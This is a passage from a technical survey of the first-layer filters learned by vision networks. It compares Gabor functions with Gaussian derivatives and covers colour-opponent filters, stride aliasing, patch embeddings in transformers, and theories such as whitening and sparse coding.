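The order $m$ is a whole number, and the filter has $m+1$ bars. The model has no separate parameters for frequency or phase. The preferred frequency across the bars is $\sqrt{m}/(2\pi\sigma)$, so for a fixed order, a finer pattern needs a narrower envelope. The filter is an odd or even function, matching the parity of $m$. *Do the receptive fields in the primary visual cortex span a variability* traces models of this type to Koenderink and to Young and his co-workers.

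The difference of Gaussians is a model of concentric fields in the retina, where a centre excites the cell and a wider surround inhibits it. *Learning parallel and hierarchical mechanisms for edge detection* gives it as

$$S(x)=k_c\,e^{-x^2/2r_c^2}-k_s\,e^{-x^2/2r_s^2}, \qquad r_c<r_s$$

Here $k_c$ and $k_s$ set the strengths of the centre and the surround, and $r_c$ and $r_s$ set their sizes. A concentric function has no orientation, so it cannot describe a striped filter. Stretching both Gaussians along one axis, or placing a positive and a negative Gaussian side by side, gives the function an orientation.

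### Weights that sum to zero

All the Gaussian derivatives have weights that sum to zero, provided the filter is large enough to hold the whole pattern, so they give no response to uniform light. Most Gabor functions do respond to it. With $x$ measured from the centre across the bars, the integral in that direction is

$$\int A\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma_x^2}\cos(2\pi f x+\varphi)\,dx = A\,\sigma_x\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{-2\pi^2\sigma_x^2f^2}\cos\varphi$$

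The sum of a Gabor function's values is zero only when $\cos\varphi=0$, which makes the function exactly odd. For every other phase, the size of the sum depends on the number of cycles per envelope width, $\sigma_x f$. At half a cycle, the exponential factor in the sum is 0.007, so the sum is close to zero, but at a fifth of a cycle the factor is 0.45.

For an even Gabor function with an envelope 1 pixel wide and a frequency of 0.2 cycles per pixel, a blank white patch produces 83 per cent of the strongest possible response if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This function might still correlate well with a learned filter that had a similar shape but weights that summed to zero, even though the learned filter would not respond to the blank patch at all.

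McCourt, Blakeslee and Cope (2009), in *Simple cell response properties imply receptive field structure*, started from three properties of simple cells: no response to uniform light, the strongest response at a preferred orientation, and no response at some other orientation. They looked for functions with all three properties among those formed by multiplying a circular envelope by a simple repeating pattern, and found two separate classes. One consists of generalised Gabor functions with balanced weights, and the other consists of "bandlimited" functions, which contain no frequencies outside a bounded range.

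A special case shows how the two classes can arise. Let the repeating pattern be $\cos(2\pi f x)-c$, where $c$ is a constant, and let $W(r)$ be the strength of frequency $r$ in the envelope. For a grating of frequency $v$ at right angles to the filter's bars, the response is proportional to

$$W\!\left(\sqrt{f^2+v^2}\right)-c\,W(v)$$

This has to be zero for every $v$, including $v=0$, which is uniform light. A Gaussian envelope makes that possible, because replacing $v^2$ by $v^2+f^2$ always shrinks $W$ by the same factor. Setting $c$ equal to that factor cancels the two terms:

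$$e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\left(\cos(2\pi f x)-e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}\right)$$

(This leaves out the envelope along the bars because it does not affect the balance.) The other possibility is an envelope with no frequencies at or above $f$, in which case the first term is always zero and no correction is needed. However, such an envelope extends infinitely in space, so a small filter could only hold a cropped version of it.

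The subtracted constant fades with the envelope, unlike the offset that Tanaka and Nakamura added to their fits, which shifts every pixel in the patch equally.

A learned filter's positive and negative weights need not cancel. Since the weights are known, a researcher can add them up before deciding whether the fitted function should sum to zero.

### How the families run into one another

As the two narrow filters showed earlier, an odd Gabor function with few cycles under its envelope is nearly a first Gaussian derivative. A pair of Gaussians with opposite signs, centred a distance $d$ on either side of the middle, belongs with them. Leaving out constant factors, the three functions are:

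| Function | Formula |
|---|---|
| Odd Gabor function | $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,\sin(2\pi f x)$ |
| First Gaussian derivative | $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,x$ |
| Pair of Gaussians with opposite signs | $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,\sinh(x d/\sigma^2)$ |

The sine curve bends below a straight line as $x$ grows, and the hyperbolic sine (sinh) bends above it. A change in the width of the envelope can absorb much of the difference. For moderate values of $z$, $\sin z\approx z\,e^{-z^2/6}$. Putting $z=2\pi f x$ gives

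$$e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\sin(2\pi f x)\;\approx\;2\pi f x\;e^{-x^2/2s^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{s^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}+\frac{(2\pi f)^2}{3}$$

So a somewhat narrower Gaussian derivative can imitate a Gabor function even when the sine is visibly curved. Suppose a filter seven pixels wide is an odd Gabor function with an envelope width of 2 pixels and a frequency of 0.125 cycles per pixel, which makes its bars 4 pixels wide. The next table compares one side of it with a Gaussian derivative of width 1.4 pixels and with two Gaussians of width 1.2 pixels, each centred 1.2 pixels from the middle. All three have the same values with the opposite sign on the other side.

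| Pixels from the centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor function | 0 | 0.624 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| First Gaussian derivative | 0 | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.247 |
| Pair of Gaussians | 0 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.251 |

Both alternative functions correlate with the Gabor function at more than 0.999. The correlations are the same on a 7×7 grid, as long as all three functions fade in the same way along the bars.

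Even filters behave similarly once they are balanced. With few cycles,

$$\cos(2\pi f x)-e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}\;\approx\;\frac{(2\pi f)^2}{2}\,(\sigma^2-x^2)$$

As the number of cycles under its envelope decreases, an even Gabor function corrected to have zero mean approaches the shape of a second Gaussian derivative with its sign reversed. Without the correction, it approaches a plain Gaussian.

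Even when a Gabor function has more bars, some derivative of a Gaussian usually comes close to it if the order can be chosen freely. Doubling the frequency of the Gabor function in the table to 0.25 cycles per pixel rules out the first derivative, which changes sign only once, but higher derivatives have more bars. Across the same seven pixels, the third derivative of a Gaussian 1.17 pixels wide correlates with the new Gabor function at 0.994, and the fifth derivative of one 1.5 pixels wide correlates at 0.998.

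### What this means for learned filters

Gabor functions missed about 21 per cent of the variance in the 7×7 filters of *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*. In the example above, replacing the Gabor function with a Gaussian derivative changed less than 0.1 per cent of the variance. A Gabor fit that misses a fifth of the variance is therefore decent evidence that a filter is striped and localised, but little evidence that it is a Gabor function rather than a derivative. The derivative might even fit the real filters better, but we can't tell from the Gabor scores alone.

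To test whether Gabor functions fit learned filters better than Gaussian derivatives do, a researcher would have to fit both families to the same filters with the same procedure. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari have fitted learned filters with functions from the Gaussian-derivative family, but scores from different networks are not comparable because filter size and smoothness also affect them. Trying five orders of derivative and keeping the best fit gives the Gaussian derivatives extra freedom, which the comparison should allow for. The difference in error for each filter would be more informative than the average error for each family.

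Even lopsided filters may not separate the two families when the patch is small. A Gabor function can have any phase, while a single Gaussian derivative is always symmetric or antisymmetric about its own centre. (A weighted sum of a first and a second derivative can be lopsided, but it needs another parameter.) However, a derivative centred away from the middle of the patch can closely match a lopsided filter. If the phase of the Gabor function from the last table is changed to 45 degrees, halfway between even and odd, a second derivative 1.9 pixels wide and centred 0.7 pixels to one side still reproduces about 96 per cent of the Gabor function's squared weights across seven pixels. One of the derivative's flanks falls partly outside the patch, where any mismatch isn't counted. On an 11×11 or larger filter that holds the whole pattern, both flanks would be visible and the mismatch would be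 easier to detect.

The choice of family hardly matters for sorting filters by orientation, because both families give nearly the same angle for a clearly striped filter. It matters more for interpreting the other parameters. One paper could describe the filter in the last table as a wave of 0.125 cycles per pixel with a phase of 90 degrees, and another could describe it as a first derivative of brightness after blurring by 1.4 pixels. The weights support both descriptions equally well, but the first suggests that the network analyses images into frequencies, and the second suggests that it measures changes in brightness.

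## Which first-layer filters does the description leave out?

Gabor functions and Gaussian derivatives both describe stripes in brightness. Many filters in a learned first layer have no clear stripes, or have stripes that differ in colour but hardly in brightness. A few look the way they do more because of engineering choices than because of the training photographs.

### An inventory of InceptionV1

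InceptionV1, a 2014 network trained, like AlexNet, to classify ImageNet photographs, has 64 first-layer filters of 7×7 pixels, applied with a stride of two. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues sorted these filters by hand into three families. Dey, Taylor and colleagues later used those families as a reference in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), where they report 28 Gabor filters. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the two main families together make up 85 per cent of the layer. The other counts below follow from that figure.

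| Family | Filters | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor | 28 | Stripes at one angle |
| Colour contrast | About 27 | One colour against a roughly complementary one |
| Uncategorised | 9 or 10 | No agreed description |

The Gabor function is the obvious model for fewer than half of the filters. The share is probably similar in other networks of this kind. In *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets*, Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022) chose by inspection to make 32 of 64 filters Gabor-like for AlexNet and 24 of 64 for ResNet-34.

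Even the filters in the two main families are imperfect examples. Olah's group called them "messy" compared with those of other networks. They suspected that the gradient, which determines how each weight changes during training, had reached the early layers only weakly, but wrote that they had no way of knowing. InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, two techniques that make deep networks easier to train. If their suspicion is right, a mediocre Gabor fit to one of these filters may reflect incomplete training, and looking for a better formula would be a waste of time.

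The mix of filter families also depends on the network's task. *Detecting Colorized Images via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that distinguishes natural colour photographs from greyscale ones that software has coloured in. Nearly all of its first-layer filters are sensitive to colour and have no apparent orientation, so a Gabor function would be a poor choice for almost the whole layer.

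Ordinary words don't help much in describing the remaining filters. MIT CSAIL published a listing that matches a network's units with labelled concepts, based on how much the areas where a unit responds overlap with the areas people have marked as showing the concept. Only 13 of 96 first-layer units reached an overlap of 4 per cent. Six matched a colour, six a texture and one the sky.

### Colour as a direction

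The simplest kind of colour filter is a single spatial pattern multiplied by a colour direction, a list of three numbers that says how strongly the pattern appears in each channel. Take the toy filter from earlier, with −1, 0, 1 in every row, and give it the colour direction (1, −1, 0):

| Channel | Each row of weights |
|---|---|
| Red | −1, 0, 1 |
| Green | 1, 0, −1 |
| Blue | 0, 0, 0 |

If a patch's left column is pure green and its other two columns are pure red, the red values in each row are 0, 1, 1 and contribute 1. The green values are 1, 0, 0 and also contribute 1, so the sum over three rows is 6. If the left column is black and the other two are white, the values in every channel are 0, 1, 1, the red and green contributions cancel, and the sum is 0. The filter therefore responds to an edge between red and green but not to the same edge in black and white.

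Averaging the three channels turns this filter into nine zeros. A perfectly regular oriented filter has vanished before the fit begins. How much of a filter survives averaging depends on its colour direction:

| Colour direction (red, green, blue) | What it compares | Share of squared weights that survives averaging |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | Light and dark | 100% |
| (0.299, 0.587, 0.114) | Light and dark, with the usual weights for greyscale conversion | 75% |
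| (1, 0, 0) | More and less red | 33% |
| (1, −1, 0) | Red and green | 0% |
| (1, 1, −2) | Yellow and blue | 0% |

The losses in the second and third rows do not harm a fit, because averaging shrinks the pattern without changing its shape. But if the red and green weights almost cancel, the average consists mainly of small irregularities that did not cancel, and a Gabor function fitted to the average describes those irregularities.

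*What's color got to do with it?* (2023) plots the first-layer filters of face-recognition networks as directions in colour space. Some point almost exactly along the direction for greyscale conversion, while others lie far from it. A network with only one first-layer filter learns the greyscale conversion. These filters are only 3×3, so a good Gabor fit to their spatial patterns would mean very little.

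### How much one colour direction captures

Real filters need not have a single colour direction. The singular value decomposition mentioned earlier measures how close one comes. It splits the matrix of weights $W$, which has one row per channel, into three products:

$$W=\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top}+\sigma_3 u_3 v_3^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\sigma_3\ge 0$$

Each $u$ is a colour direction and each $v$ is a spatial pattern, both scaled to length 1. The colour directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the patterns. The first product captures this share of the squared weights:

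$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\sigma_3^2}$$

For the red–green edge filter the share is 1. It can never fall below a third.

Suppose a filter combines a vertical edge in brightness, with direction (1, 1, 1), and a horizontal edge between red and green, with direction (1, −1, 0). If both edges use the toy weights, their squared weights sum to 18 and 12, so the first product captures 60 per cent of the total. Averaging the channels leaves only the vertical edge, which a Gabor function fits perfectly. The published R² would therefore be 1, even though the description omits 40 per cent of the filter's squared weight.

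Denton, Zaremba and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation*, used this decomposition to speed up a network whose first layer had 96 colour filters of 7×7 pixels. They kept only the first product for each filter, then sorted the filters into equal groups and gave each group one shared colour direction. With 24 colour directions, for instance, four filters share each one. They measured the resulting loss of accuracy on ImageNet photographs.

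| Colours | Increase in test error | With errors weighted by image statistics | After retraining the layers above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.1% | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 16.1% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 12 | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 24 | 1.43% | 0.4% | Not reported |

With 24 colours and no retraining, the error rose by only 1.43 per cent. That covers the cost of sharing colours as well as the cost of keeping one product per filter, so the second cost is probably smaller still. Most filters in this layer therefore seem close enough to a single colour direction for the network's purposes. (A few could be far from it without affecting the overall accuracy much.)

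The third column comes from approximations that measure an error in the weights by its effect on typical inputs. With four colours, this cut the damage to about a quarter. The three colour channels mostly rise and fall together in photographs, so an error in a rare colour combination matters less than an equal error in brightness.

Denton and colleagues also noticed that the simplified filters looked like cleaned-up versions of the originals, and that some of the milder approximations slightly reduced the test error. So part of what a single colour direction leaves out may be noise left over from training.

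### Colour opponency

Physiologists call a cell colour-opponent if some colours excite it and others suppress it. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) combines the image patches that most excite a network unit into one image, finds the main axis along which that image's colours vary, and measures the angle between that axis and the grey axis. A large angle indicates a preference for particular colours. Rafegas and Vanrell took a similar approach in 2018 and classed a unit as double-opponent if it preferred two colours of roughly opposite hue. The pairs they found were mostly red and cyan, blue and yellow, and magenta and green.

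Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, objected that a unit excited by two colours is not necessarily opponent, because it may simply respond to either. They instead classify a unit as opponent if one stimulus raises its response above its baseline response to a black image and another lowers it below that baseline. They test spatial opponency with greyscale gratings of many orientations, frequencies and phases, and colour opponency with 360 fully saturated hues. A unit that passes both tests counts as double-opponent.

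The study covered 2,490 networks trained in nine settings, most of them on small photographs. The main networks had a bottleneck, a second layer with 1 to 32 filters. When the bottleneck was narrowest, nearly all its units were colour-opponent, and most colour-opponent units were also spatially opponent. The most common colour axis ran from green to magenta.

Several controls test whether training produced the opponency. Networks with random starting weights never showed colour or spatial opponency, but that may follow from the test itself. If the layer's biases also start at zero, the response to a black image is zero, and no response after a ReLU can be lower. A more convincing control randomly shuffled the colour channels of the training images. Most colour opponency disappeared but spatial opponency remained, as expected if the networks learn colour contrasts because colours help to identify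 objects. Colour opponency was also weaker in networks trained to read house numbers, a task in which colour is of little use.

These results concern the second layer and those above it. Applied to a first layer, the test would class the red–green edge filter as unresponsive, although the filter is clearly both colour-opponent and oriented. It gives 0 for every greyscale grating because its red and green weights cancel, and 0 for every plain field of colour because the weights within each channel cancel. Coloured gratings would reveal its selectivity, as would inspecting its weights.

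In AlexNet, the colour filters ended up in one half of the first layer. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that early graphics processors (GPUs) had too little memory for the whole network, so each of two GPUs stored and computed half of it. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the 48 first-layer filters on one GPU were largely indifferent to colour, while most of the 48 on the other were colour-specific. This division appeared in every training run, whatever the starting weights, though the colour filters were not always on the same GPU. It probably arose in part because the second-layer filters on each GPU received input only from the first-layer filters on that GPU. Fitting Gabor functions to the filters on one GPU would therefore give a very different impression of the layer from fitting them to the filters on the other.

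### Filters shaped by engineering

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found that AlexNet's first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies with little in between, and that some filters were "dead", with no distinct pattern. Images of what the second layer responds to also showed artefacts, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the first layer's stride of four.

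The cause of the artefacts is aliasing, the effect that makes wagon wheels seem to turn backwards in films. If a filter moves four pixels at a time, it samples its own response only at every fourth pixel. The table shows the responses to two gratings, each scaled to a maximum of 1:

| Position in pixels | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes that repeat every 5 pixels | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
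| Stripes that repeat every 20 pixels | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

The two rows are identical, so a fine texture produces the same feature map as a coarse one. With a stride of two, the layer also samples position 2, where the fine grating gives −0.81 and the coarse one 0.81. A stride of $s$ pixels preserves frequencies only up to $1/(2s)$ cycles per pixel, which is 0.125 for a stride of four and 0.25 for a stride of two. A Gabor fit cannot show this, because the stride isn't part of the filter.

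Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride from four to two. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer dead ones, and the artefacts in the second layer disappeared. In the conference version of the paper, they report that the proportion of photographs whose correct class was missing from the network's top five predictions fell from 18.1 to 16.5 per cent. They changed the filter size, the first layer's stride and the second layer's stride together, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

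In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang proposed a later remedy that keeps the stride but blurs the feature map before discarding positions. When Leterme and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, small shifts of the image changed the network's prediction about 36 per cent less often, and top-1 error fell from 45.3 to 44.4 per cent.

A filter can look dead for more than one reason. Its output may be negative for every image, so the ReLU always sets it to zero. The weights then don't affect the network's output, their gradient is zero, and training leaves the filter roughly as it started. Alternatively, the weights may have shrunk almost to zero. The total size of the weights is worth checking before fitting a receptive-field model, since correlation ignores scale and a filter a thousand times weaker than its neighbours can still score well.

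Very strong filters may be artefacts too. Zeiler and Fergus saw a few first-layer filters dominate during training, and prevented this by scaling down any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1. In a network trained this way, the fitted amplitudes partly reflect that limit.

### When can a single filter be read?

Looking at filters one at a time assumes that each means something by itself. Olah points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that we can interpret only the first layer's weights without further work, because its inputs are pixels. To interpret weights in later layers, we first have to establish what the units they connect mean. But whether a first-layer filter means something by itself also depends on what the network does with its output.

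Consider a layer with two filters, the toy filter for vertical edges and the same filter turned on its side for horizontal edges. Replace them with their sum and their difference:

| | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Horizontal edge | −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Sum | −2, −1, 0 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Difference | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | −2, −1, 0 |

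The new filters, which are the sum and difference of the original pair, detect diagonal edges. If the original pair gives 3 and −1 for some patch, the new pair gives 2 and 4. Half the sum of these values is 3, and half their difference is −1, so the original values can be recovered. If the next step is another weighted sum, its weights can be changed to include this calculation, and the network then computes exactly what it did before. But a Gabor fit would give orientations 45 degrees away from the old ones.

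A ReLU prevents the exchange. It turns the original pair of outputs into 3 and 0 but leaves the new pair at 2 and 4, from which the same calculation still gives 3 and −1. In general, let $W$ be the matrix of filters, $A$ the next layer's weights and $M$ any invertible mixing matrix. Then

$$A\,(Wx)=(AM^{-1})\,(MWx)$$

holds for every image patch $x$, but no such identity holds for arbitrary mixtures once a ReLU comes between $W$ and $A$. The only changes that a ReLU generally allows are reordering the filters and multiplying each by a positive number. This is why it makes sense to fit the filters of AlexNet or InceptionV1 individually. Gabor filters in these networks also usually come in pairs with opposite signs, as one would expect when each keeps only one polarity after the ReLU.

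### Patch embeddings

Vision transformers, now used for much of what convolutional networks used to do, do not apply a ReLU to the output of their first layer. *Powerful Design of Small Vision Transformer on CIFAR10* (2025) describes the usual design, in which the network cuts the image into square patches, multiplies the pixels of each patch by a matrix of learned weights, and adds a vector that encodes the patch's position. This multiplication, called the patch embedding, is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals the width of the filter.

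In the standard design, the resulting vector then goes through a normalisation step, which subtracts the average of its entries and divides by their standard deviation, and then through further linear maps. The division rules out arbitrary mixtures, because most of them change the standard deviation. But the normalisation's adjustable weights can be merged into the next linear maps, and then any rotation of the vector that preserves its average leaves the computation unchanged, provided that all the weights that take the vector as input or add to it are rotated to match. A vector with hundreds of entries has an enormous number of such rotations, and each gives a different set of filters.

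The filters of a trained transformer aren't necessarily random mixtures, because Adam adjusts the size of each weight's step separately and so may favour some mixtures over others. However, a statement such as "40 per cent of the embedding filters are Gabor-like" describes only one of many equivalent versions of the network.

Principal components avoid the problem. They are the patterns that account for most of the variation among the filters, and they depend on $W$ only through $W^{\top}W$, which a rotation $R$ leaves unchanged because $(RW)^{\top}(RW)=W^{\top}W$. (The same holds after subtracting the average filter, since these rotations preserve it.) Nordström et al. (2025) display their embeddings this way in *Quick ViTs*, using the first 16 components. They found that the components looked qualitatively different between two training methods, and also between two standard transformers,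 DINOv2, which learns without labels, and DeiT III, which learns from labelled images. If this holds up, patch embeddings depend more on the training method than the first layers of convolutional networks seem to, but so far the components have only been compared by eye.

Fitting Gabor functions to principal components can misrepresent the filters. The components must be at right angles to one another, which tends to spread them over the whole patch. Localised Gabor filters can therefore have principal components that look like extended waves.

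Some recent embeddings restrict the filters further. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that generate images by removing noise. It shows, using 100,000 ImageNet images, that a few directions account for most of the variation among clean 16×16 patches, while noise spreads the variation over many more. It also discusses a network by Li and He that cuts images into patches of 64×64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers each, and passes each patch through a linear bottleneck of width 128. Every embedding filter is therefore a combination of the same 128 patterns. Any invertible mixture of those patterns would work equally well, because no normalisation separates the two halves of the bottleneck. Training therefore determines the space those patterns span rather than the individual patterns. The measurements suggest that a narrow bottleneck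 encourages the network to drop directions that contain mostly noise.

Transformers contain oriented features, though finding them may require looking beyond the individual embedding filters. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces how features combine in three transformers, including DINOv2. In all three, features for lines at different angles feed into features for curves. The paper also identifies a colour detector in an early layer and detectors for a patch's position in the image, which have no counterpart in a Gabor function.

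### Several meanings in one unit

A ReLU determines which filters a network has, but each one may not have a single meaning. Dey and colleagues instead looked for directions in the combined responses of a whole layer. They recorded InceptionV1's responses to a million ImageNet images and applied independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary as independently of one another as possible. They had first tested the method on an artificial layer of 28 Gabor filters, where it was the only one of four methods that recovered frequency, angle and phase.

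In InceptionV1's first layer, 16 components were enough for the researchers to find all three of these properties and the four colour contrasts they expected, such as green against purple. But they identified the components by eye, knowing what they expected to find, and they warn of confirmation bias. They had no expectations for the uncategorised filters, so those remain unexplained.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied a newer method, the sparse autoencoder, to the network's first five layers. A sparse autoencoder approximates the list of responses $x$ at one position in the image by a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$:

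$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training penalises the total size of the coefficients $f_i(x)$, so that only a few directions are active at once. There can be more directions than units. For the first layer, Gorton used 128 directions, twice the number of units.

The clearest results come from higher layers. One second-layer unit that Olah's group could not classify split into several kinds of feature, including brightness gradients at different angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. In the fifth layer, the method found curve detectors for orientations that no single unit covered. It also split a unit that responds to two very different curves into three features, one for each curve and one for both. The feature that responded to both grew weaker as the penalty increased.

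Gorton shows one interpretable feature from the first layer. She calls the paper a very early report and does not try to show systematically that her examples are typical, so it is still unclear whether the nine or ten uncategorised filters are mixtures of simpler features or just filters that training left unfinished. Training a sparse autoencoder on a version of InceptionV1 with cleaner filters might help distinguish these explanations, because that version should have fewer unfinished filters but not necessarily fewer mixtures.

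## Why do networks without biological constraints learn oriented filters?

Theorists often explain the oriented receptive fields of V1 as a result of biological constraints. Artificial networks face few of these constraints, yet their first layers often learn similar filters. Researchers can now explain fairly well which frequencies the first layer responds to, but less well why the filters are striped and why each one occupies only part of its patch.

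### The constraints on V1

*Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) lists several features of cortex that ordinary artificial networks lack. *Efficient Sparse Coding in Early Sensory Processing* (Lörincz, Palotai and Szirtes, 2012) emphasises the energy that spikes and synapses use. The table compares these and a few related constraints with a typical trained network.

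| Constraint in V1 | Closest counterpart in a trained network |
|---|---|
| Neurons communicate in spikes, and their responses to the same image vary | The same patch always gives the same output |
| Every spike and every active synapse uses energy | Large outputs cost nothing extra, though training often penalises large weights |
| A cell has a limited number of connections | The designer limits each filter to a small patch, but every weight inside the patch is free |
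| Input comes from centre-surround cells, with separate ON and OFF cells for light above and below the background | The filters act directly on pixels |
| A cell excites all its targets or inhibits all of them (Dale's law) | Weights can have either sign and can change sign |
| Cells in the same area influence one another | First-layer units usually have no such connections |
| A synapse changes according to activity that is available at the synapse | Training adjusts each weight using the error of the whole network |
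| Firing rates cannot fall below zero | Outputs cannot fall below zero after a ReLU |

Only the last row matches closely. The limit on connections matches in part, since an 11×11 filter cannot cover the whole image but can still fill all 121 of its pixels with stripes.

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, does not favour small filters the way the energy used by synapses does. Lörincz and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half the energy used by a spike goes to the electrical responses it causes in the receiving cells. A small receptive field needs fewer synapses and therefore saves energy. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so four weights of 1 incur the same penalty as a single weight of 2.

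### Theories that derive the shape

A Gabor function describes a filter but doesn't explain why a network learns it. To explain that, researchers start from a goal, such as saving energy or removing redundancy, and work out which filters would achieve it for photographs.

Atick and Redlich proposed in 1990 that early vision removes redundancy. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so transmitting each one separately repeats much of the same information. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.9. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives two outputs with a variance of 1, from these filters:

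| | Left pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Difference | 2.24 | −2.24 |

This operation is called whitening. It amplifies the difference 4.4 times as much as the sum, because the difference normally varies much less. In a full patch, the principal components replace the sum and difference. They are patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated across patches, and for photographs they look roughly like gratings. Coarse gratings vary most, so whitening amplifies fine ones more. If the finest gratings contain mostly noise, amplifying them is harmful, and the best filters whiten only the components whose signal is much stronger than the noise.

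Whitening does not determine the filters completely, since any rotation of the whitened outputs is also uncorrelated with a variance of 1. Independent component analysis (ICA), which Bell and Sejnowski applied to photographs in 1997, chooses the rotation whose outputs are least like a Gaussian distribution. One measure of this is the excess kurtosis, which for an output $s$ with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 is

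$$\mathbb{E}[s^4]-3$$

For an output with zero mean and unit variance, excess kurtosis is the fourth moment minus 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian. An output that is zero nine times out of ten and otherwise $+\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$ with equal probability has a fourth moment of 10, so its excess kurtosis is 7. Edge detectors behave somewhat like this on photographs because most patches contain no strong edge at the right place and angle. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) ran ICA on 100,000 ImageNet patches and obtained filters resembling AlexNet's first layer. The leading principal components of the same patches were waves spanning the whole patch.

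Sparse coding, introduced by Olshausen and Field in 1996, approximates a patch $x$ by a weighted sum of learned patterns $d_i$ while keeping the activities $a_i$ low:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \Big\|x-\sum_i a_i d_i\Big\|^2+\beta\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The function $S$ penalises activity, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Zylberberg and colleagues point out that Olshausen and Field imposed no other biological constraint. Olshausen and Field's learning rule also violated a biological constraint, because each synapse needed information about many distant cells. Zylberberg and colleagues replaced that rule with one that uses only local information and still obtained oriented fields.

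Ruslim and colleagues included many more of the constraints in the table. Their model has 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory spiking neurons, with input from 512 simulated ON and OFF cells. Every synapse learns from spike timing. Trained on natural images, the model developed Gabor-like fields and sparse activity without an explicit penalty on activity. However, it sets a target firing rate for each neuron and an upper limit on its total synaptic weight, so some pressure towards economy remains.

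Sparse coding does not always produce small filters. When Lörincz and colleagues trained a version with 16 times as many patterns as inputs, the patterns tended to be large. Removing the leading principal components from the images first hardly helped. The patterns became small and clean only after a more robust method separated the large-scale structure of the images from unusual local detail.

### A consistent energy profile

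None of these theories describes ordinary training, in which the only goal is usually to name the object in the photograph. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) set out to measure what such training produces before explaining it. They compared whole sets of filters by their energy profiles, which show how sensitive a set is to each principal component of the image patches. For $K$ filters $w_k$ and a component $u_i$ of length 1, the profile is

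$$e_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k^{\top}u_i)^2}$$

Each product $w_k^{\top}u_i$ is the response of one filter to one component. The profile has one value per component, and since the components are roughly gratings, it acts as a frequency response for the whole layer.

Chowers and Weiss trained networks from two widely used families, VGG and ResNet, on three sets of photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), and CelebA (celebrity faces). The table gives the correlations between energy profiles.

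| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 from different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 with different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG11 trained on true and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG11 before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

All the trained profiles were highest at intermediate frequencies. The low correlations in the last row are less informative than they look, because the starting profile is nearly flat and has little shape to compare. High correlations are also easier to obtain between smooth, single-peaked curves than between irregular ones. Even so, correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across random starts are very consistent. VGG and ResNet agree less closely, with a correlation of 0.80, which leaves 36 per cent of the variance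 unshared.

### Does the network need this profile?

Sensitivity to intermediate frequencies might help a network recognise objects, because very fine detail is often noisy and very coarse variation often comes from the lighting. Chowers and Weiss tested this explanation in two ways.

They first froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained the rest of the network. This goes further than the experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, who froze a first layer that had already learned its filters. With VGG networks on CIFAR-10, freezing mattered less in deeper networks, and the deep ones performed practically as well as they did with a trained first layer. The higher layers evidently compensated for the random filters.

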